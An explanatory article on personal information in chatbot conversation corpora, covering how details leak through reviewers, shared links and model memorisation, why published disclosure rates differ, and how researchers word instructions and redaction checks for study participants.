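# Personal information in chatbot training dialogues: how it leaks, how leakage is tested, and what redaction and collection rules achieve

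## What chatbot conversations reveal and how the details get out

A conversational corpus is a stored collection of conversations between people and chatbots, along with any attached data, such as the time of each message, the user's country or the user's answers to a survey. AI companies keep these collections to train and evaluate their models. Academic researchers gather them to study how people use chatbots, and some publish theirs. The conversations often contain personal information because people paste in emails, medical questions and job applications, complete with names and addresses. How easily a stranger can see that information depends on where the corpus came from, what people wrote in it and who has access.

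### Where the conversations come from

Any company that runs a chatbot accumulates logs. Google saves a user's Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on, and uses them to improve its services, including by training generative AI models (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). Outside researchers rarely see such logs, so some have set up their own chatbot services. One of these produced WildChat, a corpus of more than a million conversations. The service offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to anyone who agreed to share the conversations, and it did not ask for an account or a name, according to *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of what WildChat's users disclosed.

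Volunteers can also donate their past conversations. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 ChatGPT users five dollars each, plus a little more for extra files, to request their copy and donate it. The users donated about 138,000 conversations, some from December 2022. The researchers did not collect the file with each donor's name, phone number and email address, but they warn that the conversations may still identify the donor. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 212 of whom also gave their Google search and YouTube histories.

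Donors wrote their messages before any study began, so nobody could ask them to leave out personal details. Researchers can ask this of paid participants who write for a study. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) uses two corpora written by such participants. Those who wrote for *Community Alignment* were told to stay anonymous and leave out personal details. PRISM's researchers obtained informed consent and removed personal details.

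Users also put conversations on the web themselves with the "share" button in most chatbots, which copies a conversation to a web page with its own address. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of web pages, for such addresses and collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They argue that these conversations are more authentic than those in WildChat, whose users knew that researchers were recording them. That is probably right, but people who expect no audience presumably also take less care over what they disclose.

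### One conversation, detail by detail

Consider an invented example. A user asks a chatbot to translate a cover letter from English into German, and pastes in the text:

> Dear Sir or Madam, I am applying for the post of laboratory manager. For six years I have been the water-quality officer in Aldermere. Before that I worked at Corvan Dairy, where my former manager, Peter Lund, will gladly give you a reference. Between the two jobs I spent a year caring for my father after his stroke. At weekends I volunteer for the Green Party. Yours faithfully, Marta Ellison

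Her email address follows the signature. The chatbot returns the letter in German, so the log now holds every detail twice, once in the user's English message and once in the chatbot's German reply. Redacting only the user's messages, or only the English text, leaves a full copy behind.

Privacy researchers sort such details by what a reader can do with them. A direct identifier is enough by itself to name or reach one person. A quasi-identifier can identify someone only when combined with others. A sensitive attribute is a fact whose exposure can harm a person, and one detail can be both sensitive and identifying. *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more concrete labels, designed for finding personal information in dialogue. The table applies both sets of labels to Marta's conversation.

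| Detail | Whom it concerns | Kind | Label in the scheme of Roller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta Ellison" | Marta | Direct identifier | Person |
| Email address | Marta | Direct identifier | Email |
| Water-quality officer | Marta | Quasi-identifier | Profession |
| Aldermere, a small town | Marta | Quasi-identifier | City |
| Six years in the post | Marta | Quasi-identifier | Date or time |
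| Corvan Dairy, former employer | Marta | Quasi-identifier | Organisation |
| A year away from work | Marta | Quasi-identifier | Date or time |
| Volunteering for the Green Party | Marta | Sensitive attribute and quasi-identifier | Organisation, for the party's name |
| Application for a post as laboratory manager | Marta | Sensitive while her employer does not know | Profession, for the job title |
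| Request for a German version | Marta | Quasi-identifier | None |
| "Peter Lund", former manager | Peter Lund | Direct identifier | Person, social relation |
| Father's stroke | Marta's father | Sensitive attribute | Social relation, for "father" |

The labels have no category for political opinions or illnesses, although a catch-all category covers any other characteristic that could single a person out. Roller and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly covered indirect identifiers, because annotators find them hard to mark consistently.

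Computer scientists usually speak of personally identifiable information (PII), meaning details that point to a person, such as a name, phone number or address. The GDPR uses a broader term, "personal data", which its *Article 4 Definitions* defines as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A software engineer would probably not count Marta's six years in the post as PII, but they are personal data as long as someone can work out that the letter is hers. The GDPR also lists special categories of personal data, which Karnam and colleagues used to sort what their donors had disclosed. These include health and political beliefs, so they cover both the stroke and the volunteering.

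### What deleting the name leaves behind

Redaction means removing or masking personal details in text, or replacing them with labels or invented values. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an automated process replaced names and places in 202,590 donated ChatGPT conversations with generic labels such as "person" and "location". Other tools look for narrower patterns. The scan in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) covers email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, card and government numbers, web links that contain a personal handle, and names recognised with high confidence. On Marta's letter, this scan would probably catch her name, her email address and Peter Lund's name. It would miss the details in the other nine rows of the table.

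Those rows are enough to find Marta. A small town is likely to have only one water-quality officer, in which case her job and town identify her about as well as her name does. Suppose a more careful editor also removes the job title, and that Aldermere has 3,000 adults, of whom 20 once worked at Corvan Dairy and 30 volunteer for the Green Party. Either fact alone leaves at least 20 candidates. But if the two facts are unrelated, the expected number of other residents who share both with Marta is 19 × 29 / 2,999, or about 0.2, so she is most likely the only one.

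People who already know her, such as colleagues, neighbours and her present employer, could most easily make the connection. Some of them could also do her the most harm if they learned her politics and her plan to leave from the letter. Removing the quasi-identifiers as well would help, but it would not stop attribute inference, which is deducing a fact that a person did not state. For example, the request for German already hints at a move abroad. Zaman and Garimella found that a language model could often infer a user's country and gender from real chat histories, even after they had removed the messages in which users described themselves.

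Pseudonymised text has lost its direct identifiers, but someone with further information can still link it to a person. The GDPR's wording, which the EU's railway agency reproduces in ERA's *Pseudonymisation*, adds that the holder must keep that further information separately and protect it. Anonymised text is text from which no one can reasonably identify anybody. The two are easy to confuse. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes storing participants' account numbers from Prolific, a recruitment platform, in a separate file with no key linking them to the responses, and concludes that the published dataset "cannot be re-identified". Without a key, nobody can trace a response through the account number, but participants may still be identifiable from what they typed about themselves, as the paper's own scan of the text implies.

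Lawyers also dispute whether the same text can be personal data for one holder but not another. Korff (2025) sets out the argument that it depends on what the holder knows and can find out, which would let researchers share pseudonymised data freely with outsiders. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position is not yet law.

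A redaction tool's precision is the share of flagged items that are truly personal, and its recall is the share of personal items that it flags. If a tool flags the two names, the email address and, by mistake, "Sir or Madam", its precision is three out of four and its recall is three out of the twelve details in the table. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a commercial detector flagged fragments of program code as web addresses, which lowers precision. They also found that the software used to clean WildChat often missed personal details in an unusual format, which lowers recall.

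Marta's conversation also puts Peter Lund and her father at risk. Lund agreed to give a reference but not to appear in a corpus, and even without his name he could still be identified as a former manager at Corvan Dairy. Her father is even easier to find, because anyone who identifies Marta has also identified him and learned about his stroke. Users often share other people's information like this. Family and friends were among the most frequent subjects of the personal data that Karnam and colleagues found, and Mireshghallah and colleagues found private emails and text messages that users had pasted in word for word. Even if Marta signed a consent form, a researcher would not know what the two men would have wanted.

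### Three routes of exposure

Marta's letter can reach a stranger if someone reads the log, someone publishes it, or a model trained on it repeats part of it.

Some employees, contractors and researchers can read stored chats as part of their job. Google states that human reviewers, including trained staff of outside firms, read a subset of Gemini chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to those firms, but this does not by itself remove names from the text. Because the reviewed copies are no longer connected to the account, they remain when a user deletes her history, and Google keeps them for up to three years.

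In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said that users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see but allows them some personal information in projects on personalisation. Four accounts are enough to establish that reviewers see personal data, but not how often. Court orders and break-ins can open the same logs to people with no role in the service, and an intruder may copy all of them, whereas a reviewer sees one chat at a time. Research teams also share conversations when they send text to an outside AI model for labelling. Karnam and colleagues chose an OpenAI model for this because OpenAI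 already had the conversations.

Anyone can download a published corpus, and its makers cannot recall the copies. Share links can also make conversations public, without anyone deciding to release a dataset. In July 2026, Google's search results included conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had shared by link, some reportedly with names and addresses, according to Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that they included CVs with contact details and work histories, much like Marta's letter. Anthropic answered that users choose what to share and that nobody can guess the links. The sharing screen included a notice that anyone with the link could view the conversation, but TechSpot noted that it gave no clear warning that a search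 engine might list it.

The same thing had already happened to nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations and, according to the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*, to far more from Elon Musk's Grok. Removing pages from search results comes too late to protect much of the material. Nolan found that after Anthropic did this, many of the links still worked for people who had them, and other people had already saved copies.

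The trained model is the least direct route. Developers build a language model by pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, and then fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. User conversations are mostly used in fine-tuning, though a published corpus of them can also end up in the web text that another developer uses for pretraining. At either stage the model may memorise some of what it processes, storing specific text or details that someone can recover by querying it. That person needs access only to the model, not to the log, and almost anyone can use a popular chatbot. But the model must have memorised the detail, and the person needs a query that brings it out. Someone with a copy of the model can also compute the probability it assigns to any given sentence.

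Chat logs provide less evidence for this route than for the other two. Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that companies update their models with users' conversations and that language models are prone to leaking what they have memorised, but they rely on earlier research into memorisation in general and did not test for memorisation using WildChat. If a model has memorised Marta's letter, deleting the chat from the log will not remove the letter from the model.

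## Measuring what people disclose to chatbots

Anyone who keeps or wants to publish a conversational corpus needs to know how much personal information it contains. Published audits report rates from about 5% to over 70%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the auditors counted and how they looked for it.

### The steps of an audit

1. Draw a sample of conversations, and decide how many may come from the same person.
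2. Choose the categories to count, such as names, health or political views, and decide whether details about other people and invented characters qualify.
3. Run a detector over the text. This can be a set of search patterns for things like email addresses, a commercial service that finds names, or a language model with written instructions.
4. Check a subset by hand, including conversations in which the detector found nothing.
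5. Report, for each category, the share of conversations and the share of users with at least one disclosure.

A few heavy users can dominate a chat log, so a sample of all conversations may not show what a typical user asks for. Mireshghallah and colleagues drew about 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking at most one from each IP address as a rough stand-in for a user. In that sample, users most often asked for an explanation. In a second sample without this limit, they most often asked for a story, because certain users requested stories repeatedly.

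Stories also complicate the choice of categories because they contain many names, ages and places that may not belong to any real person. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) handles this by instructing a language model to extract only what users disclose about themselves in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public corpus. This rule excludes fictional characters, but it also excludes real third parties, such as Marta Ellison's father and former manager, so an auditor who adopts it should count other people's details separately.

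Mireshghallah and colleagues checked their model by hand, reading 20 conversations for each category it had assigned. They dropped four categories in which the model was right less than 70% of the time, and for the remaining sensitive topics it was right 87% of the time on average. These figures measure only precision. To measure recall, or the share of sensitive conversations that the model caught, an auditor must read unflagged conversations too.

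The unit of measurement can change the reported disclosure rate more than any of these factors. In the same corpus, Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 22% of turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it) and 35% of conversations, and by mid-2025 most of their 300 donors were disclosing some. Planning redaction requires the rate per message, and estimating how many people a leak would affect requires the rate per user.

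### Names and sensitive topics in WildChat

*Trust No Bot*, the 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, is an early audit of real chatbot logs that remains useful because it measured personal details and sensitive subjects separately. The researchers searched for personal details with a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service, which looks for more than 20 kinds of PII. They classified the subjects by writing two taxonomies and having GPT-4 apply them. The first lists 21 tasks, such as translation, code editing and personal advice, and the second lists sensitive topics, such as health, finances, job applications, personal relationships and erotic content. Marta's letter would count as translation in the first and as a job application in the second.

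The detector found PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Both tasks involve pasting in a document, along with any names and addresses it contains, though people do not usually think of either task as personal.

The paper also reports detected PII in over 70% of queries. This figure counts every query in which the detector flagged at least one item of any kind, so it is not the share of people who revealed something about themselves. Most of the flags were names of people and organisations, while email addresses, postal addresses and IP addresses were among the rarest. Many of the names came from stories and may be invented. The detector also mistook some program code for organisations. It was wrong about every string it labelled as an international bank account number, although most of these were access keys for online services, which a thief could also use.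 Translation and code editing are surprising places to find personal details, but if their figures also count queries with at least one flag, both tasks are below the average for the corpus.

WildChat had already been cleaned before the audit, which lowered the count. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories in the corpus, reports that WildChat's makers removed more personal information after Mireshghallah and colleagues warned them about what remained. Repeating the audit on a later version would therefore probably give a lower count.

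Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive topic that the usual definition of PII excludes, such as sexual preferences or drug use. In one example, a user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a very small dose. The PII detector found nothing because the question contains no name, number or address. For topics such as hobbies, it flagged PII in fewer than half of the conversations. An audit that relies only on a PII detector will therefore miss many conversations that users would most want to keep private.

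### Personal details in shared conversations

In *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had shared by link. They discarded the chatbots' replies and used search patterns to mask obvious items such as email addresses. They then used a language model on their own computer to search the text for 44 kinds of private detail. It flagged 9,623 disclosures in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1% of the total.

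The rate was 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. ChatGPT supplied 87% of the conversations, so the overall figure mostly reflects ChatGPT. The researchers rated about three-quarters of the disclosures as low risk, typically an isolated detail that does not identify anyone by itself. They rated 21% as high risk and 2.6% as critical, a level that includes working passwords and the health records of identifiable people.

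The table gives the main types, with shares of the 8,846 disclosures that the model placed in a single category.

| Type of detail | Disclosures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Location, mostly addresses | 3,485 | 39% |
| Profile: names, jobs, family, demographics | 2,217 | 25% |
| Official numbers and account names | 1,030 | 12% |
| Contact details | 829 | 9% |
| Financial details | 447 | 5% |
| Health | 327 | 4% |
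| Passwords and access keys | 250 | 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 49% for "user identifiers", a group that does not appear in the detailed results. Profile details, official numbers and contact details total 46%.

Three privacy experts checked the model's work on 200 conversations. Its precision was 83% and its recall 69%. It reported location details about twice as often as the experts did, partly because it flagged mere mentions of a city, so location probably should not rank first in the table. It reported profile details only about 60% as often as the experts did, partly because it missed jobs and employers, the kind of quasi-identifier that would reveal who Marta is.

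The missed conversations may affect the overall rate even more, because the model flagged only 8% of the corpus and even a modest rate of misses among the rest can exceed the number it flagged. The model passed 117 of the 200 conversations as clean, and the experts found a disclosure in 31 of those, or 26%. If the same were true of the 92,211 conversations that it passed in the full corpus, about 31% of all the shared conversations would contain a disclosure, almost four times the published rate. That figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the researchers chose a mix of conversations with and without privacy issues for the check, and the ones the model passed may not be typical.

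Mollaeefar and colleagues also looked at when in a conversation people disclose personal information. They selected the conversations in which the user's own text exceeded about 20,000 characters, which made up about 2% of the corpus, and found disclosures in 407 of them (20%). They then divided each of the 407 into quarters by number of user messages. The first three quarters contained 13%, 12% and 15% of the disclosures, and the last contained 60%.

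The researchers suggest that users may become less cautious as a conversation goes on. They acknowledge that the task could explain the pattern just as well, if users begin with background and give specifics when they are needed. The result is also based on 1,182 disclosures, about three per conversation, so a few chats with many late disclosures could explain much of it. It does not apply to ordinary short chats, and in half of the shared conversations the user wrote no more than 335 characters in total.

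Disclosures are spread much more evenly over a user's whole history. Zaman and Garimella found that, on average, 52% of a donor's messages with personal information were in the first half of their ChatGPT history. The median donor had disclosed something within the first 14% of the history. An auditor can therefore sample from any period of someone's use, but should read each long conversation to its end.

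### Why the rates differ so much

The lowest rate, about 5%, comes from *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025). Serenari and Lee needed real messages containing names because they were building a tool that replaces names before a message leaves the user's device. They ran Amazon's PII detector over ShareGPT, a corpus of about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share through a browser extension. The detector flagged 3,461 conversations, but the researchers read these and found that some contained no PII.

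| Study | Conversations | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serenari and Lee | ShareGPT, first turn only | Any PII flagged by Amazon's detector | About 5% of first turns |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Shared by link, user messages only | 44 kinds of private detail, found by a language model | 8% of conversations |
| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | Donated ChatGPT conversations | Personal health information | 21% of conversations |
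| Zaman and Garimella | Donated ChatGPT histories | 20 kinds of personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| Karnam and colleagues | Donated ChatGPT histories | Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 22% of turns, 35% of conversations |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | WildChat, one per IP address | Any PII flagged by Azure's detector | Over 70% of queries |

Mireshghallah and colleagues also ran Azure's detector on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and found PII in more than half of the queries. Serenari and Lee audited the same corpus, so the gap between 5% and more than half must come mostly from differences in method rather than differences between users. The Azure results include names of organisations, which are common in ordinary requests. Serenari and Lee looked only at the first turn of each conversation, so they missed whatever users added later.

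Estimates for a single subject, such as health, depend just as much on what each study counts. Mollaeefar and colleagues found 327 health disclosures in 100,342 conversations, or about one in 300. Mireshghallah and colleagues labelled 4.1% of their conversations as healthcare, but that label covered even a general question about the minimum age for taking steroids. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports explicit personal health information in 21.3% of about 180,000 conversations, but its categories include the age, gender or job that a user mentions as background to a question about health or fitness. The rate falls to 3.6% when the study counts only its two highest levels of risk, which cover highly sensitive histories and details that could easily identify someone.

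The share of conversations that contain personal details depends partly on how long the conversations are. If each message independently had a 5% chance of containing a personal detail, 5% of one-message conversations would contain one, compared with 64% of 20-message conversations. Karnam and colleagues counted an average of 6.0 turns in donated conversations and 1.7 in WildChat conversations. Two services whose users are equally careful could therefore have very different rates per conversation.

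The studies also sampled different kinds of users. People who share a link have usually accepted that someone else may read the conversation, so Mollaeefar and colleagues regard their 8% as a lower bound for chatbot use in general. Some WildChat users may have come because they feared that OpenAI would ban them for making the same requests directly. Karnam and colleagues accepted only donors with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so their results describe committed users.

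Donated histories are probably the best guide to ordinary use, since the donors were not writing for a study or a reader. One of the two figures of about 35% is a share of messages and the other a share of conversations, so they don't show that the two independent teams agree. The comparable figures are 34.5% and 22%. The teams also recruited in different countries and used different models to detect personal information, and Karnam and colleagues' model matched human judgement on 79% of the turns they checked. Someone planning to collect full histories could reasonably expect personal information in between a fifth and a third of the messages. This range is a poor guide to a corpus such as PRISM, whose participants wrote for a study.

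### How sensitive users think their chats are

Counting disclosures in an audit doesn't show whether users would mind a stranger reading them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people in the United States who use ChatGPT at least once a month, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, about as sensitive as their browsing history, and less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

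Respondents also did not expect much privacy. On a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their personal finances and 27% their mental health. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what people say and what they do. Users may also find the help worth the risk.

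Each respondent then judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. The average scenario scored 38 out of 100 for appropriateness. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the score by about four points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving personal information in the text lowered it by two points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by about one. Neither the recipient (a hospital, a university researcher or a large technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference. Consent and redaction help by only a few points and leave the average scenario well on the disapproving side of the scale. The sample had a larger share of Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole, so the exact percentages may not hold for all American users.

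### Demographics and political views

Few figures exist on how often people tell a chatbot their age, gender, religion or politics, and most are indirect. Mollaeefar and colleagues left religion, race, political opinion and sexual orientation out of their audit's categories, arguing that people rarely state these directly and that judging what a conversation implies is too subjective. Their audit therefore has no category for Marta's volunteering for the Green Party.

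Mireshghallah and colleagues assigned the topic "politics and religion" to 0.7% of their conversations. These include questions that reveal little about the person asking, such as how to bring down the government of North Korea, so the 0.7% is not a count of users' political views.

The most detailed figures come from Zaman and Garimella, who sorted the 428,865 messages with personal information in their corpus into 20 categories. Work and education made up the largest share, at 25%. Religion made up 3.0%, ethnicity and citizenship 2.4%, political views 1.5%, age 1.5% and gender 0.3%. More than 6,000 messages contained political views, about 0.5% of all messages in the corpus. The mix also varied by country. Among Nigerian users' messages with personal information, ethnicity and citizenship made up 5.2%, about twice the overall share.

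These figures probably understate how often demographic details appear. The 20 shares add up to 100%, so each message was apparently counted in only one category. If a user writes "I am a 34-year-old nurse and my back hurts", the message might be counted under health or work, and the age would not be counted. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that age, gender and job were the most common kind of disclosure in its health-related conversations, which suggests that this happens often. An auditor can avoid the problem by allowing several labels per message.

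Researchers have also surveyed users about what they tell chatbots. Tran and colleagues found that 19% of respondents had discussed politics with ChatGPT and 9% had discussed religion, though a person can discuss politics without taking a side. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict people's privacy choices, summarises a survey by Zufferey and colleagues in which chatbot users said they often shared details of their work and education, and rarely their religion or political views. This matches the order that Zaman and Garimella found in real messages. Self-reports on delicate subjects may be unreliable, however. Tran and colleagues noted that their respondents reported much less sexual role-play than studies of chat logs have found.

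Political views may need more protection than users would ask for. Respondents in that survey considered them less sensitive than their chatbot conversations, but the GDPR puts them in the same specially protected category as health data. They can also be hard to find by random sampling. If only one message in 200 states a political view, a random hand check of 200 messages would contain one example on average, and more than a third of such checks would contain none. An auditor measuring how often users reveal their politics therefore has to search for political views specifically.

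## Writing instructions about what participants should not disclose

Researchers who recruit people to write new conversations can ask them to leave out personal details, set a task that needs none, and choose which survey questions to ask. Several teams have published the wording they used and the checks they ran afterwards. They mostly report finding little or no personal information, though the tasks may be the reason rather than the instructions.

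### Identifiers that a study need not collect

The simplest protection is not to record identifiers. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 283 participants chatted with two AI models side by side and chose the better answer at each turn. The web application stored their messages, their choices, the time of each action and a random session number. It did not store names, email addresses, IP addresses or browser fingerprints (technical details that can distinguish one person's browser from another's). The researchers needed participants' Prolific account numbers to pay them, but promised to delete the numbers within 30 days of the end of data collection.

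For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used a chatbot to answer exam-style questions. They replaced each participant's Prolific ID with a random string of ten letters and digits, which stops readers from looking up the account but still shows which conversations came from the same person.

How much a participant number reveals depends on how much that person wrote. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers, and published 38,961 attempts labelled with participant numbers. About 50 people wrote 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each. A reader could learn a lot about someone from 600 conversations, even if none contains a name. Researchers who do not need to link a person's conversations can give each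 conversation its own number.

### The wording of the instruction

The instruction in the user-simulator study began "Please do not enter any sensitive personal information" and gave name, address, health details and financial information as examples. Ganguli and colleagues warned participants not to include personally identifiable information about themselves. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants to describe their values in a short text without "personally identifiable details like your name, address or email".

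If Marta Ellison had pasted her cover letter into the user-simulator study and followed its instruction exactly, she would have deleted her name and email address, and perhaps the mention of her father's stroke. She would probably have kept her job, her town, her former employer and her volunteering for the Green Party, because none of them resembles the four examples. Under PRISM's wording, she would have had no reason to delete the stroke either. An automated scan would also miss most of what she kept, so the instruction and the scan protect much the same information. The main exception is health, which the user-simulator instruction mentions and most scans do not look for.

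All three wordings also concern the participant's own details. Marta could obey any of them and still leave in Peter Lund's name.

A better instruction would probably name the details that people overlook. It could ask participants to leave out or disguise employers, job titles, small towns and exact dates, both for themselves and for anyone else they mention, and to consider whether a colleague or neighbour would recognise them. This suggestion needs testing, because people may not read a long list, and participants who worry about every detail may write less naturally.

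### When and where to repeat it

The user-simulator researchers put their instruction in the risks paragraph of the consent page and repeated it in the task instructions that followed, so participants saw it twice before typing anything. In PRISM, the request to leave out identifying details accompanied one survey question, and the conversations took place later on a different website. Two cyberattacks on that site interrupted some participants, most of whom came back hours or days later and may well have forgotten the request by then.

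A reminder during the conversation might help more than a second notice at the start, since most disclosures in Mollaeefar and colleagues' very long conversations came near the end. A reminder is less necessary in a study with five-turn conversations.

The instruction should also cover every text box participants fill in, because someone who is careful in the chat may still mention an illness or a job when explaining a preference. Kirk and colleagues collected written feedback after each conversation, averaging 29 words. Ganguli and colleagues had participants describe each planned attack in advance. In the user-simulator study, participants explained their choices in at least 12 words each, but the paper's account of the later scan mentions only the messages to the chatbot.

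### Invented details and assigned personas

Researchers can also have participants write as a persona, a short profile of an invented person. In Persona-Chat, an early example from 2018, crowdworkers each received a few sentences about a made-up person and chatted with one another in that role. Any job or hobby they mentioned should belong to the character. A translation study could use the same method to obtain a letter much like Marta's, with an invented applicant, employer and town.

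Such instructions make the dialogues less realistic. The user-simulator study offers indirect evidence of how much this can matter, although its role-players were language models rather than people. The study trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had people compare them. An assistant trained with a model instructed to act like a user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained version, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real WildChat messages won 58%.

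Giving the role-playing model a persona, such as an impatient user, barely helped. On an automated benchmark, the assistant trained with personas won 51% of comparisons against one trained without them, with a margin of error of almost three points. People are probably more convincing than models at playing a role, but they too may write tidier and more cooperative messages than someone with a real problem. The simulator that worked best was trained on real users' messages, so using it does not avoid the privacy problem.

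As a compromise, researchers can let participants bring their own task but change the names, places and dates. However, someone who later checks the text cannot tell an invented employer from a real one. An invented age or job may also contradict the participant's survey answers. Researchers could ask participants to mark the messages that contain substitutions.

### Asking for demographics

Many studies need demographic information about their participants, which can identify people even if the conversations do not. Ganguli and colleagues collected it through an anonymous survey about gender, age, ethnicity, education, sexual orientation and disability. They received 115 responses and had no means of linking them to the transcripts, so they could not study whether people from different backgrounds attacked the models differently.

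Other studies exist mainly to answer such questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, the corpus whose participants were told to stay anonymous. It records which chatbot answers people in five countries prefer, and readers can link the conversations to each participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. When asked about politics, 8% of participants in the United States and 18% in Italy chose "Prefer not to say".

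Even broad categories can single out a participant when they are combined. The paper's tables for the United States use four age groups, three genders, six answers on ethnicity, five levels of education and seven answers on politics. These allow 4 × 3 × 6 × 5 × 7 = 2,520 combinations for 672 participants, so many participants are probably the only person in the corpus with their combination. A stranger could not identify them from this alone, but a colleague who knows that someone took part, and knows their age, ethnicity and education, might find their entry and learn their politics.

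Asking participants to stay anonymous in their messages does not reduce this risk, because the researchers supply the identifying details themselves. They can lower it by asking fewer questions, using broader categories, or publishing only the answers that other researchers are likely to need.

### PRISM's personal conversations

These choices were hardest in PRISM, because its purpose required conversations about personal subjects and detailed information about the participants. Kirk and colleagues wanted to learn how people's preferences about chatbots vary with their background and values. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Each participant completed a survey and then talked to some of 21 language models, which produced 8,011 conversations, or about five per person.

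The researchers asked each participant for six conversations. Two could be about anything. Two were to be about something important to the participant, such as work, religion, family, relationships or politics, and two about something that people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree on. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, 61% of the conversations (4,898) are in the values and controversy groups. Kirk and colleagues call the conversations "highly personal" and mention views on abortion, disputes at work and intimate relationships.

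The consent form explained that the researchers would publish the data in pseudonymised form and would not collect IP addresses or contact details. It said that demographic answers and short written survey answers could identify a participant, but it did not say this about the conversations. Neither the form nor the three conversation prompts asked participants to keep personal details out of the conversations.

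The survey covered age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Participants could decline to answer any question on these topics. They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, and the researchers published the original answers, including 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. An unusual description could single someone out. The survey and conversation files use the same user IDs, so a reader can match an account of a workplace dispute to the writer's age, religion and marital status.

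A single conversation often reveals much less than this. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested whether Kimi K2.6, a large language model, could infer seven characteristics of a participant from one PRISM conversation. The model did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency, and not for age, education, marital status, ethnicity or religion. The survey file therefore discloses facts that the model could not reliably infer from one conversation, though the result might differ if the model read all of a participant's conversations.

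Kirk and colleagues also checked the text for personal information using scrubadub, a program that replaces email addresses and phone numbers. It changed 167 of the 38,183 texts that participants had written. The researchers read all 167 and found no personal information.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. All of the flags were false alarms, and the researchers did not read the other 38,016 texts to see what the program had missed. The program did not check for names, employers or towns, so in Marta's letter it would have found only the email address. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that PRISM's makers removed personal details, but the makers themselves say they found none and did not edit the participants' messages. They acknowledge that participants could still be re-identified. Their terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone, and participants can ask to have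 their data removed.

### Whether the instructions work

The table compares four corpora written by paid participants.

| Study | Task | What participants should leave out | Check afterwards | Personal details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-simulator study | Writing with an AI assistant | Name, address, health and financial details | Scan of all messages; hand review of flagged messages and a random sample of the rest | No count given |
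| Kirk and colleagues | Free choice, values and controversies | Name, address and email, in the self-description | Scan for emails and phone numbers; hand review of flagged texts | None in 167 flagged texts |
| Chang and colleagues | Exam-style questions | Not among the paper's listed privacy measures | Language model; hand review of flagged participants | 1 of 823 participants |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Provoking harmful answers | PII about themselves | Search patterns; hand review of a sample | No count given |

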